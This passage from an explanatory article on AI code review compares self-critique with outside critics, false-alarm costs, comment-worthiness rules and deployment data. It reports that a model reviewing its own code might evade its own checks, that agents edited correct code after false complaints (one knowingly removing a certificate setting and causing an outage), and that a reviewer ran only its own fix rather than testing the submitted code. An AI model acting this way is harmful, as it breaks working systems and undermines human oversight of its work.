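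In the main experiment, both critics started from the same tests, with five starting sets for each of four Python projects. Sonnet 5, acting as its own critic, caught an average of 78 per cent of the remaining defects. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra caught 17.8 percentage points more (95 per cent interval 3.9 to 34.7).

Over half of the additional catches (39 of 66) came from one run in which Sonnet's replies failed because the first broke a formatting rule and the second hit a length limit. Without that run, the gap shrinks to 12.9 points. One project had ten remaining defects. Sonnet caught five of them in all five runs, while GPT-5.6 Terra caught all ten in four runs and seven in the other. The defects Sonnet missed involved how closely two numbers must agree. This is the closest these experiments come to showing a blind spot that a model has both when writing code and when criticizing it, although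 the length limit also cut off a reply in two of Sonnet's runs. Since the critics knew which defects remained, the experiment measures whether they could write a test for a defect, not whether they would have noticed it.

In an earlier experiment by Otterson, a measurement error made Claude appear to have a blind spot. A limit on output length had silently cut off Claude's longer replies, and the software had recorded them as failures. As a result, the outside critic seemed to have an enormous advantage, with a p-value of 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶. After Otterson corrected the error, the two critics differed on only five defects, all in one project, and the result was no longer significant.

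### OpenAI's check on its own reviewer

The same underlying model writes and reviews code in OpenAI's Codex. Trębacz and colleagues recognise that it might learn to evade its own checks, and they looked for signs of this in ordinary use. The reviewer commented on 36 per cent of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely on its own. Authors changed their code after 46 per cent of those comments, compared with 53 per cent of the comments on code that people had written. OpenAI concludes that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both kinds of code.

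The small gap is weak evidence for or against shared blind spots. Developers may know less about code that Codex wrote and so be slower to change it, or Codex may receive different kinds of task. More importantly, the figures cover only comments that the reviewer made, so the percentage could stay the same even if the reviewer missed all of Codex's characteristic mistakes.

Trębacz and colleagues also measured the reviewer's recall on known problems in OpenAI's own code under different limits on how much it could think. At every limit, the reviewer found a larger share of the known problems in human-written code than in Codex's, and its recall on Codex's code fell faster as the limit tightened. Shared blind spots would produce this pattern, but so would bugs in Codex's code that are harder for any reviewer to spot. Testing another company's reviewer on the same two sets of code would help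 tell these explanations apart.

That test probably understates any shared blind spot, because its known problems came from comments that an earlier version of the reviewer made and people then confirmed. A defect that every version of the model overlooks could not have entered the test.

### A different model or a better one?

The formula shows why ability usually counts for more. In the first example, the two reviewers missed 40 and 50 per cent of defects with a correlation of 0.5, and both missed 32 per cent. A team could replace the second reviewer in one of two ways:

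| Second reviewer | b | r | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| the original | 0.5 | 0.5 | 32% |
| equally good, less similar | 0.5 | 0.3 | 27% |
| better, just as similar | 0.3 | 0.5 | 23% |

Gorbett and colleagues measured this trade-off with 15 open models from five families. They trained simple classifiers to read from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true, then counted how often two models both accepted a false claim. Errors were less correlated between models from different families (0.26) than between models from the same family (0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower, at 8.9 per cent compared with 9.8. With a second type of classifier, the correlation was again lower for pairs from different families, but the share was slightly higher, at 8.9 per cent compared with 8.4. Two families contributed only one model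 each, and these models were less accurate, which partly hid the benefit of pairing different families. When the researchers excluded them, the benefit was still at most one percentage point.

Accuracy had a larger effect. The classifiers were more accurate than the models' own yes-or-no answers, and switching to them reduced shared errors from 13.3 to 9.1 per cent. Nearly all of that reduction came from the first term of the formula, ab, while the part due to correlation barely changed.

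These models judged short claims that someone else had written, and Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more correlated when one model checks another's output. The averages also hide large differences, since the share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent, depending on the pair. A team would learn more by testing two particular models on its own past bugs than by checking that they come from different companies. *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that models fail in different ways but that combining them does not uniformly reduce the risk, and it gives similar advice.

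The pairing experiments fit this account. Claude improved GPT-5.5's programs because it was better at the problems, and the weaker GPT-5.5 found no more of Claude's failures than Claude did. In Song's study, the outside model that helped was also the strongest reviewer, while the cheapest outside model did no better than Claude. So the first choice for a critic should be the model that finds the most real defects, even if it also wrote the code. If the team can afford a second review and has two models of similar ability, it makes sense to use the other model for it, which is likely to bring a real but modest gain.

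### Is the human reviewer independent?

Human reviewers seem to have learned differently from the model that wrote the code, while a second model may not have. Zietsman cites a 2025 study of software tests in which language models' errors clustered tightly while human errors were spread widely. If the same is true of review, a person's misses would correlate less with a model's than another model's would.

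People and models share many programming habits, though, because models learned to program from code that people wrote. Most of the unassisted programmers who attempted the "/safedir" task also failed to write a secure function. Reviewers who don't think to check for null values would not notice when a model's code fails to handle them because it was trained on code with the same omission.

A reviewer also loses some independence by reading the critique first. Suppose the critic misses 40 per cent of defects and the reviewer, working alone, would miss 50 per cent. If their misses were unrelated, only 20 per cent of defects would get past both. If she checks only the lines the critic marked, the 40 per cent that the critic missed all get through. The experiments with CriticGPT and with GPT-4's reviews came closer to the second case, since their participants were independent of the critic only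 until they saw its comments.

Giving a critic different information may matter more than using a different model. *We Fixed the Scorer First* cites an experiment with 2,880 scenarios in which AI systems had to approve or reject proposals, some of them risky. When several models voted on the same evidence, they approved 62.9 per cent of the risky proposals. When the check drew on independent sources, the figure was 22.9 per cent. A reviewer who knows only what is in the pull request is in the same position as the voting models, because she has the same incomplete description as the generator and the critic.

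A human reviewer has more to add if she knows the work that the software is for. All four models missed the rule about which medical codes can be the main diagnosis, but someone who handles hospital bills might know it by heart. If she wrote down one example of a code that the program must reject, a test could find the defect without her having to find the faulty line, regardless of which models wrote and reviewed the program.

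## What do false alarms and nitpicks cost?

A second critic finds some defects that the first one missed, but it also adds false alarms that a reviewer has to check. Checking takes time even when she decides correctly, and if she decides wrongly, she may break working code. After enough false alarms, she may stop reading closely and miss the true warnings too.

### Time spent checking

*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), a study in industry, reports that reviewers needed about 10 minutes to decide whether a static analyser's warning was real, and about 3 minutes when a language model had explained it. Becker, Chen and colleagues write in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) that engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss a mistaken report. For each report, the engineers had to answer one simple question, whether a particular change in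 behaviour was intended. By contrast, Trębacz once needed an hour to find out that a dismissed comment was right.

The harm from false alarms may also depend on the reviewer's experience. *ConceptRM* (2026) warns that junior developers may accept a confident false comment without question, while senior developers spend their time disproving it. The paper does not measure either effect.

### Correct code made worse

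Farrag measured what happens if a developer applies the fix that comes with a false alarm. Six models rejected supposedly correct programs and proposed 406 fixes, of which 17.5 per cent failed the tests or did not run. Some of those programs turned out to be defective, so the models were right to reject them. Excluding those programs, 35 of 121 fixes (29 per cent) broke a working program, with a 95 per cent interval of 14 to 44 per cent.

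Coding agents often act on bad suggestions that a person could ignore. Code authors at OpenAI often have Codex address review comments, and Anthropic offers a setting that applies a review's findings directly to the code. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), standard agents edited source files after more than half of mistaken complaints, even when they had not said they agreed. Requiring agents to record what they had tested before they replied cut needless edits by 38 to 60 per cent. Simply telling agents to stand firm was riskier, as one model then left the code unchanged after 54 to 70 per cent of valid bug reports about unfinished work.

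The damage can be worse when the agent cannot check the complaint. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) falsely blamed agents' correct work for later problems. In one case, a manager blamed a working certificate setting for a fault on a website. The agent recognised that removing the setting would disable secure connections, but removed it anyway and caused an outage. The worst of 14 models damaged correct work in 60 per cent of runs. The rate in ordinary review is probably much lower, because Mao and colleagues deliberately kept the deciding facts from the agents, whereas an agent can test most review comments against the code.

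### Warnings that nobody acts on

In *What Is Code Review For?*, Glyph defines alert fatigue as people losing the ability to reliably evaluate reports of possible bugs because too many are false. The usual evidence for it is how many warnings developers leave unaddressed. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) cites a study of 30 open-source Java projects in which developers never addressed 56 per cent of the security warnings from static analysers. They dismissed more warnings from tools whose descriptions were complex or hard to act on.

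That figure doesn't show that false alarms caused developers to neglect the warnings. They may have been right to neglect many of them, or had more urgent work. To measure fatigue, researchers would have to vary the number of false alarms and count how many true warnings developers then miss.

Maintainers sometimes abandon a source of reports altogether, even though it still finds some real flaws. The curl project used to pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, but it permanently closed the scheme after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5 per cent, according to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026). The scheme differs from a company's own critic because payment attracts careless reports.

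Friction between authors and reviewers has the least evidence behind it. Anthropic advises teams to require a cited line of code for certain claims, because a false comment can put the author through "a round trip". It also recommends suppressing new nitpicks after the first review, so that a one-line fix doesn't reach "round seven on style alone". This advice suggests customers have run into the problem, but Anthropic gives no figures for how often it happens or how much time it wastes.

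### When is a comment worth making?

Trębacz and colleagues combine these costs in a rule for OpenAI's reviewer. A comment is worth making if this quantity is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that a correct comment saves 60 minutes of later debugging and that any comment takes 5 minutes to verify. A false alarm costs another 10 minutes, perhaps for a discussion with the author. If p is the chance that the comment is right, it pays when:

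60p − 5 − 10(1 − p) > 0, so p > 15/70 ≈ 21 per cent

The threshold depends mostly on what is at stake:

| Minutes saved if the comment is right | Chance of being right needed |
|---|---|
| 3 (a nitpick) | never worth making |
| 60 (an ordinary bug) | 21% |
| 600 (a costly latent defect) | 2.5% |

The nitpick isn't worth raising even if it is certainly true, because it takes 5 minutes to verify and saves only 3. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a spelling mistake in a comment in a personal research notebook.

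A clearer comment can lower the probability at which a suspected bug is worth flagging. For the ordinary bug, that probability is 29 per cent if verification takes 10 minutes, and 19 per cent if an explanation cuts that to 3 minutes.

A team can use the same time estimate to decide whether to ask a critic for explanations. In Farrag's projection for 100 programs, 10 of them buggy, asking for an explanation and a fix adds about two false alarms, which take half an hour to check at 15 minutes each. But the explanations also locate nearly all of the ten bugs, so asking for them saves time overall if each bug located spares the developer more than about 3 minutes of searching.

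### Why a useful warning can look like noise

Suppose that a critic warns of a flaw that would cost 600 minutes next year, and that such warnings are right one time in ten. The warning is worth making:

0.1 × 600 − 5 − 0.9 × 10 = +46 minutes

A developer who thinks only of the hour she might spend on the bug this week will value it differently:

0.1 × 60 − 5 − 0.9 × 10 = −8 minutes

She will dismiss the warning as noise and give it a thumbs-down. A critic tuned to her reactions would learn to leave such warnings out, and her reviews would seem to improve. None of the studies described here tests this inference from the rule.

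The way companies tune their reviewers makes it plausible, however. Anthropic uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts collected after the merge, and GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* describes tracking reactions and whether developers resolve a problem before merging. Zhao, in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, treats bugs that developers had not resolved by the merge as false positives. Cursor, which makes Bugbot, says in *Bugbot Learned Rules and MCP Support* that the reviewer also creates rules from reactions and replies and disables those that stop being useful. Most of this feedback arrives long before a latent defect does any harm.

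Cursor's reviewer also learns from what human reviewers write, which could restore some of the lost warnings if those reviewers consider longer-term effects. A company could also use evidence that emerges later. For example, it could run the critic on past changes that caused incidents, as Datadog did, and reward it for warnings that would have helped.

### Few safe comments or many doubtful ones

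A critic's developers can also set directly how readily it comments. McAleese and colleagues did this for CriticGPT with a search that runs each time it writes a critique:

1. The system makes the critic quote a passage from the answer, called a highlight, and the critic writes four versions of a critique that starts this way.
2. The reward model from the critic's training scores the four, and the system keeps the best two.
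3. The critic extends each of these with another highlight and comment, again in four versions. The system keeps the best two of the eight and repeats this step twice more.
4. The search has now produced 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 critiques. The system chooses the one with the highest total score:

score = reward + length weight × number of highlights

Suppose a cautious critique has two highlights and a reward of 1.0, while a longer one has five highlights and a reward of 0.4. With a length weight of 0.1, the cautious critique scores higher, 1.2 to 0.9. Raising the weight to 0.3 makes the longer one score higher, 1.9 to 1.6.

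McAleese and colleagues tried four weights, which gave averages of two, three, four and five highlights, and they normally used the one that gave four. Critiques limited to a few safe comments miss more of the severe problems, while critiques with more comments miss fewer but contain more hallucinated bugs and nitpicks. A company can choose where to set this tradeoff without retraining the critic.

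The search can't replace training. With ordinary ChatGPT, it made critiques more thorough, but they never reached high precision. Contractors working with CriticGPT still achieved a better balance of thoroughness and precision than any point on the curve.

The length weight is also cruder than OpenAI's later rule. It adds the same bonus for a highlight on a security hole as for one on a variable name, so only the reward model can keep out trivial comments. The later rule scores each comment by its own probability and stakes. But a critic has to estimate both, and it is particularly hard to estimate how much harm a defect will do before it has done any.

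### Why OpenAI chose precision

For the reviewer that developers see, Trębacz and colleagues accepted "modestly reduced recall" in exchange for fewer false alarms. Their main reason is that people bypass a slow or noisy safeguard. They also argue that a reviewer of real pull requests often has to guess what the author intended, so many apparent problems are misunderstandings. Developers in a Microsoft survey cited by *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* were also willing to let an analysis tool miss some problems if it raised far fewer false alarms.

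The table of thresholds supports the opposite choice where a missed defect wastes a lot of time. If a missed defect wastes 600 minutes, a critic can be wrong 39 times out of 40 and still save 10 minutes overall, because the 39 false alarms take up 585 minutes and the real warning takes 5 to verify.

That calculation assumes that the reader checks the fortieth comment as carefully as the first. Suppose instead that she acts on only a fraction a of the correct warnings. The rule then becomes:

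p × a × cost saved − cost of verification − (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

If a = 0.5, the threshold for the 600-minute defect rises from 2.5 to about 5 per cent. If a = 0.1, it rises to 21 per cent, the same as for an ordinary bug. The disagreement between the two policies is therefore largely about how fast attention falls as false alarms accumulate, and studies of ignored warnings don't measure that.

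OpenAI's choice is sensible for a reviewer that handled more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day in October 2025, most of which presumably carried little risk. It is harder to defend for changes to encryption, payments or medical software, where a team could pay a specialist to read every doubtful finding. Developers' preferences are also an imperfect guide, because developers spend time on false alarms but users often suffer when the software fails. OpenAI lets teams choose a different balance through written guidelines.

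### Labels, limits and second models

Severity labels let readers apply different standards to different comments. GitHub (2026) marks Copilot's comments as High, Medium or Low and groups similar ones, so a complaint about a variable name appears once even if the name occurs twenty times. Anthropic's reviewer separates bugs to fix before merging from minor points, and teams can limit how many minor points it lists, for example to five, and see only a count of the rest. GitHub says that "silence is better than noise", and Copilot makes no comment in 29 per cent of its reviews.

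Labels help only if the critic judges severity well. In the CrossAudit study, Claude Sonnet reported more problems than its rival but graded few of them as serious, so a reader who skipped the comments it graded as minor would have missed real defects. Sorting claims by importance doesn't make them more accurate either. When Guo and colleagues sorted a reviewer's evidence by its importance to the decision, the reviewer's threshold for rejecting patches shifted, but it got no better at telling good patches from bad.

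A second model can filter out doubtful comments before anyone sees them. In *BitsAI-CR* (2025), such a filter raised an AI reviewer's precision from 54.5 to 67.1 per cent, which reduced the number of false comments per correct one from 0.83 to 0.49. But a filter also removes some correct comments, so higher precision alone doesn't show that the filter was worthwhile.

*Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025) describes a stricter process. Several reviewer models score their own comments on three questions, and the system discards comments that score poorly on either of the first two, which are meant to catch nitpicks and hallucinations. It ranks the rest by the third score and keeps only the top few. Another model then merges the lists and drops any comment that only one reviewer made. This last step could remove comments about latent defects, because a single reviewer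 may well be the only one to notice a subtle flaw. In the CrossAudit study, repeated readings found some defects only occasionally.

Agreement among models is also weak evidence that a problem exists. *Refute-or-Promote* describes a case in which more than 80 agents, including some assigned to refute the claim, unanimously agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a serious flaw. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist.

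Farrag tested a filter that checks each complaint by running the critic's proposed fix alongside the original program. The filter dismisses the complaint if the two behave identically on every generated input, or if the fix fails where the original works. It dismissed 62 of 195 complaints about supposedly correct programs, which lowered the rate of false rejections from 12.5 to 8.6 per cent, but the share of buggy programs accepted rose from 0.8 to 1.2 per cent. The filter was right to keep many of the other complaints. In 82 cases the fix and the original gave different results, and the written requirement supported the fix in 57 of those.

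### Asking for a failing test

A stricter rule lets the critic report a bug only with a test that fails because of it. For the "/safedir" function, the test would request "/safedir_private/x" and check for an error.

Becker and colleagues used failing tests in this way at Meta. For each risky code change, a model inferred what the author was trying to do and listed ways it could go wrong. It then put those mistakes into copies of the old code and wrote tests that passed on the old code but failed on the faulty copies. If one of these tests also failed on the author's change, it might have found a real bug or a change in behaviour that the author wanted. The team therefore used fixed rules and language models to filter the results, which cut human checking by about 70 per cent.

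The researchers sent 41 reports to engineers, who confirmed 8 as real bugs, four of which would have caused serious failures. That is a precision of 19.5 per cent, just below the 21 per cent threshold for an ordinary bug. But with the minutes used above, and 600 minutes for each serious failure, the reports took up 535 minutes and saved 2,640. The sample is small, and the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 34 per cent, but even 10 per cent would be well above the threshold for a serious defect.

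Requiring a test for each warning would also block some correct warnings. In *WitnessGym*, Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents the type and location of a bug and asked them to write a test that exposed it. The best of six combinations of agent and model, Codex with GPT-5.4, succeeded in 68.9 per cent of 1,300 cases. Newer models would probably do better, but agents succeeded less often when bugs were deeper in a chain of function calls, and human reviewers can easily miss these bugs too.

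The invoice example shows how the rule might affect a whole review. If the critic can write a test for 68.9 per cent of its four correct findings, about 2.8 of them would remain, and recall would fall from 50 to 34 per cent. The rule would remove the three nitpicks and two hallucinated bugs, but not the false alarm about old invoices, because a test that requests an eleven-year-old invoice does fail. Precision would rise from 40 to about 73 per cent.

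A critic that can run code may still not test its own claims. Farrag gave a coding agent based on GPT-6.2 Astra permission to run Python during its reviews. It ran commands in 171 of 300 reviews, but in 168 of those it replaced the submitted program with its own fix and ran only that. It accepted none of the buggy programs but rejected 18 per cent of the supposedly correct ones. A useful rule would therefore require the test to fail on the submitted code as well as pass on the critic's version.

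A sensible rule would require a failing test only for claims about behaviour, and would show unproved warnings separately if the possible damage is large. A team that required a failing test for every comment would never hear about duplicated functions or a misleading name.

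## What do the records of deployed AI reviewers show?

In several published counts, developers accepted between half and three-quarters of the comments that deployed AI reviewers made, though a few counts are far lower. "Accept" can mean anything from rewriting the code to closing a discussion thread. Data on acceptance is plentiful because review platforms log these responses automatically. There is much less evidence on whether AI review reduces the number of defects that reach users.

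### What the companies report

By December 2025, OpenAI's AI reviewer was checking every pull request inside the company, as well as more than 100,000 a day for outside users. Developers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7 per cent of its comments. More than 80 per cent of reactions to its comments were positive, but that figure leaves out developers who ignored a comment without reacting. Trębacz and colleagues also saw fewer merged pull requests that later needed a bug fix. This result matters more than the other figures, but they don't quantify it or explain what they compared.

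Anthropic runs its AI reviewer on nearly all of its own pull requests. In March 2026, it reported that the share receiving substantive comments had risen from 16 to 54 per cent after it introduced the reviewer. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1 per cent of the findings as incorrect. That figure depends on how many findings the engineers judged. If they judged only 20 of 1,000 findings and marked 5 as incorrect, the company could report 0.5 per cent, although a quarter of the judged findings were wrong.

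Findings were also sparser in large changes. The reviewer averaged 0.5 findings in pull requests of under 50 lines, or more than one per 100 lines, and 7.5 in those of over 1,000 lines, or fewer than 0.75 per 100 lines. Large changes often contain repetitive code with little to find, but the reviewer may also miss more in them, and these averages are consistent with either explanation.

### Fifty-four thousand comments on GitHub

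For *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues collected 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers in 341 popular Python projects. They counted a comment as resolved if someone on the project had marked its thread resolved.

| Reviewer | Comments | Marked as resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 45,668 | 72.9% |
| Cursor | 6,778 | 67.2% |
| Codex | 2,267 | 54.8% |

Copilot's lead doesn't make it the best reviewer, because a reviewer that concentrates on bugs will look worse. Developers accept comments about documentation, naming and structure more readily than comments about bugs (74 per cent against 67 per cent across the three reviewers). Only 18 per cent of Copilot's resolved comments concerned functional defects, compared with about 88 per cent for Cursor and Codex. The paper also gives inconsistent dates for the pull requests, so it is hard to tell which versions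 of the products wrote the comments.

Cynthia and colleagues then tried to measure usefulness by dropping comments that only an AI agent had resolved and adding those that a developer had acted on without closing the thread. By this measure, 37,512 of 53,086 comments (71 per cent) were useful. The best predictor of usefulness was an attached code suggestion, which the developer can apply directly on GitHub. Developers accepted 75.5 per cent of comments with a suggestion and 64.6 per cent of those without, so acceptance reflects how easy a comment is to apply as well as how valuable it is. Comments without an explanation had the highest rate, 84 per cent, because most of them dealt with surface matters such as wording and layout.

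None of this predicts much about what happens to a single comment. The researchers' statistical model scored 0.58, where 0.5 would be guessing. The outcome must depend mostly on other things, perhaps the project, the author's workload or whether the comment is right.

To find out why comments stayed unresolved, the researchers read developers' replies to 470 of them. The most common reason for rejecting a comment was that the code was deliberately written that way (112 cases), followed by mistakes in the comment itself (67). In another 114 cases, the developer had accepted the comment but left the thread open. Developers also put off 25 suggestions that they considered valid or potentially useful, and accepted the flaw as a reasonable trade-off in 19 cases, though some of those flaws could do harm later.

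The replies are a small and probably unusual sample. Of 15,652 unresolved comments, 14,596 received no reply, and developers may be more likely to answer a comment that annoys them.

### Seventy per cent resolved, or seventy per cent unresolved?

Cynthia and colleagues cite earlier work by Goldman and colleagues in which 60 to 70 per cent of AI comments stayed unresolved, nearly the reverse of their own result. Both could be accurate. Suppose that authors respond to 100 comments like this:

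| What the author does | Comments |
|---|---|
| changes the code and closes the thread | 25 |
| closes the thread without changing the code | 45 |
| changes the code and leaves the thread open | 10 |
| does neither | 20 |

Counting closed threads would give a resolution rate of 70 per cent, while counting changed code would give 35 per cent and leave 65 per cent unresolved. Goldman and colleagues appear to have checked whether comments led to code changes, so different definitions may explain much of the gap. Nobody has published the real proportions for the four rows.

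The samples also differ. A project that dislikes its AI reviewer can switch it off, so a study like that of Cynthia and colleagues will tend to include more comments from projects that like theirs.

Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, cites two other figures that often appear in these comparisons, a 73.8 per cent resolution rate for automated comments at the appliance maker Beko and 7.5 per cent from Google. The Google figure is the share of all reviewer comments that code authors addressed by applying an edit a model had suggested, so it doesn't measure an AI reviewer.

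### What an accepted comment proves

Even a comment that leads to a code change may not lead to a repair. Alenezi gives the example of a function that reads a quantity and should reject zero and negative numbers. A reviewer points out that it accepts −3, and the author then makes four further versions:

| Version | What changed | Does the platform show the comment as outdated? | Does it reject −3? | Does it reject zero? |
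|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing yet | no | no | no |
| 1 | the layout of the line | yes | no | no |
| 2 | a new check for negative numbers | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | a helper function with the correct check | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | the helper function again | yes | yes | no |

The comment looks resolved from version 1 onwards, and a test of the reviewer's example passes from version 2 onwards, but only version 3 is correct. The defect returns in version 4, in a function that the reviewer never commented on.

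Alenezi simulated such histories for 441 review comments on small programs. A rule that treated a comment as resolved once its line had changed was wrong in 72.9 per cent of cases where the problem remained. (It is a coincidence that Copilot's resolution rate is the same.) Rerunning tests of the disputed behaviour whenever relevant code changed reduced the figure to 11 per cent and caught 80 per cent of the defects that came back. The histories were artificial, so these percentages don't apply to real projects. The GitHub study also relied on people closing threads rather than on changed lines. But the simulated histories show how a repaired defect can return without anyone reopening the discussion.

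Judging comments by acceptance can also make a harmful comment look like a success. One developer told Newman and colleagues about AI comments that made no sense but looked plausible, so people changed working code and introduced problems. A correct comment can also look like a failure because a busy author dismissed it.

Defects that the AI reviewer misses don't affect the acceptance rate. In the earlier invoice example, the author might accept the four correct findings and the three nitpicks and reject the other three comments. Acceptance would then be 70 per cent, close to the rate on GitHub, even though four of the eight defects went into the product.

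### Merged pull requests

Some researchers look instead at what happens to the whole pull request. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents' pull requests that reviewers had commented on but not formally approved or rejected. Projects merged 45.2 per cent of the 281 that only automated reviewers had commented on, and 68.4 per cent of the 1,176 that only people had commented on.

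This difference is poor evidence about the quality of the reviews. Maintainers are more likely to read a change they want, so a change with no human comments may be one that nobody wanted. And a critic that exposes a bad change should make that change less likely to be merged.

Chowdhury and colleagues blame noisy comments for the abandonment of pull requests. They searched the comments on 98 abandoned pull requests for terms that suggest a substantial problem, such as a crash, a vulnerability or poor performance. In 59 of the 98, at most 30 per cent of the comments contained such terms. But they didn't run the same search on merged pull requests, which may have had just as much noise. The account with the most abandoned pull requests (36) was github-advanced-security, which posts alerts from code scanners such as CodeQL, so the result isn't only about language models.

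### Fixes, reverts and busy authors

Researchers have to look for evidence of latent defects after the merge. They can count later bug fixes, reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) and incidents that affect users, but each count is incomplete. A security flaw that nobody has exploited causes no incident, and duplicated code can slow a team for years without anyone reverting it.

Later fixes also depend on how busy the author is. Suppose that 15 per cent of all pull requests are bug fixes, whatever came before them. An author who opens one more pull request in the following week has a 15 per cent chance of opening a fix. For an author who opens five more, the chance is:

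1 − (1 − 0.15)⁵ ≈ 56 per cent

The second author's code would seem to need repairs almost four times as often, even if it were just as good.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at a software company that had told its engineers to use AI to double their output of merged pull requests. It compares AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within seven days after an AI-written pull request was merged, against a base rate of 45.5 per cent.

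To test whether this result meant that AI-written code has more bugs, He and colleagues added a placebo outcome that defects should not affect, whether the developer opened a pull request for a new feature. That was also more likely after merging AI-written code, by 4.8 points. They estimated the difference between the two effects at 0.3 points, slightly less than simple subtraction gives, and it could easily be chance (p = 0.78). Developers were busier after merging AI-written code, with no clear shift towards repairs.

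The placebo is a good safeguard against a false conclusion. But the comparison is between AI-written code and other code, and automated reviewers checked most of both, so it doesn't measure what AI review achieves. It also matches a fix to an earlier pull request only by author and repository, so the fix may concern unrelated code. The longest window was 14 days, which is too short for many latent defects to appear.

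The share of pull requests that are reverts can also mislead, because it can fall while the number of reverts rises. He et al. estimate that by April 2026, using AI had led developers to open 1.8 times as many pull requests as before and 1.4 times as many reverts. A team that used to open 1,000 pull requests, including 20 reverts, would now open 1,800, including 28 reverts. The share would fall from 2 to about 1.6 per cent, even though the team would have 40 per cent more reverts.

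### What reviewers say about relying on AI

Platform logs record that somebody approved a change but not how carefully they read it, so researchers have to ask developers. Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers for their November 2026 study, in addition to running the large survey cited earlier. Of the survey respondents asked about this, 78 per cent said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 4 per cent said it had made them worse. *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (Ramesh, Bose and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier and much smaller trial in which opinion was less favourable. Nine developers received a reviewer built on models that are now old, and after fifteen days four of them said it saved them time.

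However, 54 per cent of the developers in the larger study found that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time. The survey can't establish whether the 46 per cent who often worried about their own reviews after relying on AI were right to worry, since people don't know which defects they have overlooked.

Developers reported helpful strategies for every severe problem except overreliance. To make the AI reviewer more accurate, they gave it instructions specific to their team or ran it several times. When it was too wordy, they asked for shorter comments. When code authors ignored its comments, some reviewers endorsed the good ones. Overreliance may be harder to fix because a reviewer gets no sign that she has read too little of the code, whereas she can see that a comment is wrong or too long.

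Developers who used AI for review found it slightly harder to keep up with the volume of pull requests than those who didn't. The interviews suggest that overloaded reviewers turn to AI, not that AI overloads them, so workload confounds this comparison much as it does the count of later fixes.

### Before human approval, or instead of it?

In most of these deployments, the AI reviewer comments first and a person still approves the change. In the pull requests Chowdhury and colleagues examined, no automated reviewer formally approved a change on its own.

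People can review less even when the rules don't change. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from 39 to 21 per cent, while the share that a person approved without comment stayed at about 50 per cent. Towards the end of the period, the company also began to approve some changes automatically after an AI review, so AI review had begun to replace human review as well as precede it.

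Meta has made the replacement explicit for routine work. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe RADAR, a system that had reviewed 535,290 code changes and merged 331,720 of them, some with no human review at any point. A typical change has to pass several checks:

1. Fixed rules exclude sensitive changes, such as those to open-source code or to code covered by financial-reporting law.
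2. A risk model estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident. By default, only the safest 5 per cent qualify if a person wrote the change, but the safest half can qualify if it comes from an automated task with a clean record.
3. A language model reads the change. It accepts only if every part belongs to a list of safe types, such as removing unused code or adding tests, and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10.
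4. Changes written by bots then wait for a set time before they merge, so that a person can still reject them.

When a change written by a person passes the first set of checks, its author can merge it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. If it passes stricter checks, it can skip the later review too.

Developers reverted RADAR's changes at a third of the rate of other changes, and incidents were one-fiftieth as common. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a causal estimate, and the risk model alone could account for much of it. They give the example of a model that flags 10 per cent of changes and catches 60 per cent of those that cause incidents. If 10 of 1,000 changes cause incidents, the rates are:

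flagged changes: 6 / 100 = 6 per cent
other changes: 4 / 900 ≈ 0.44 per cent

The unflagged changes are already more than 13 times safer before a language model reads them, and RADAR's usual thresholds are much stricter than this. The low incident rate is therefore evidence that the whole process of selecting and checking changes works, but not that the AI reviewer in particular does.

A footnote in the paper is more relevant to the choice between human and AI review. Experts examined all the incidents and apparently judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. They made that judgement in hindsight, and only about failures serious enough to count as incidents. RADAR can also merge refactoring without human review, and refactoring that makes code harder to change would probably cause neither an incident nor a revert.
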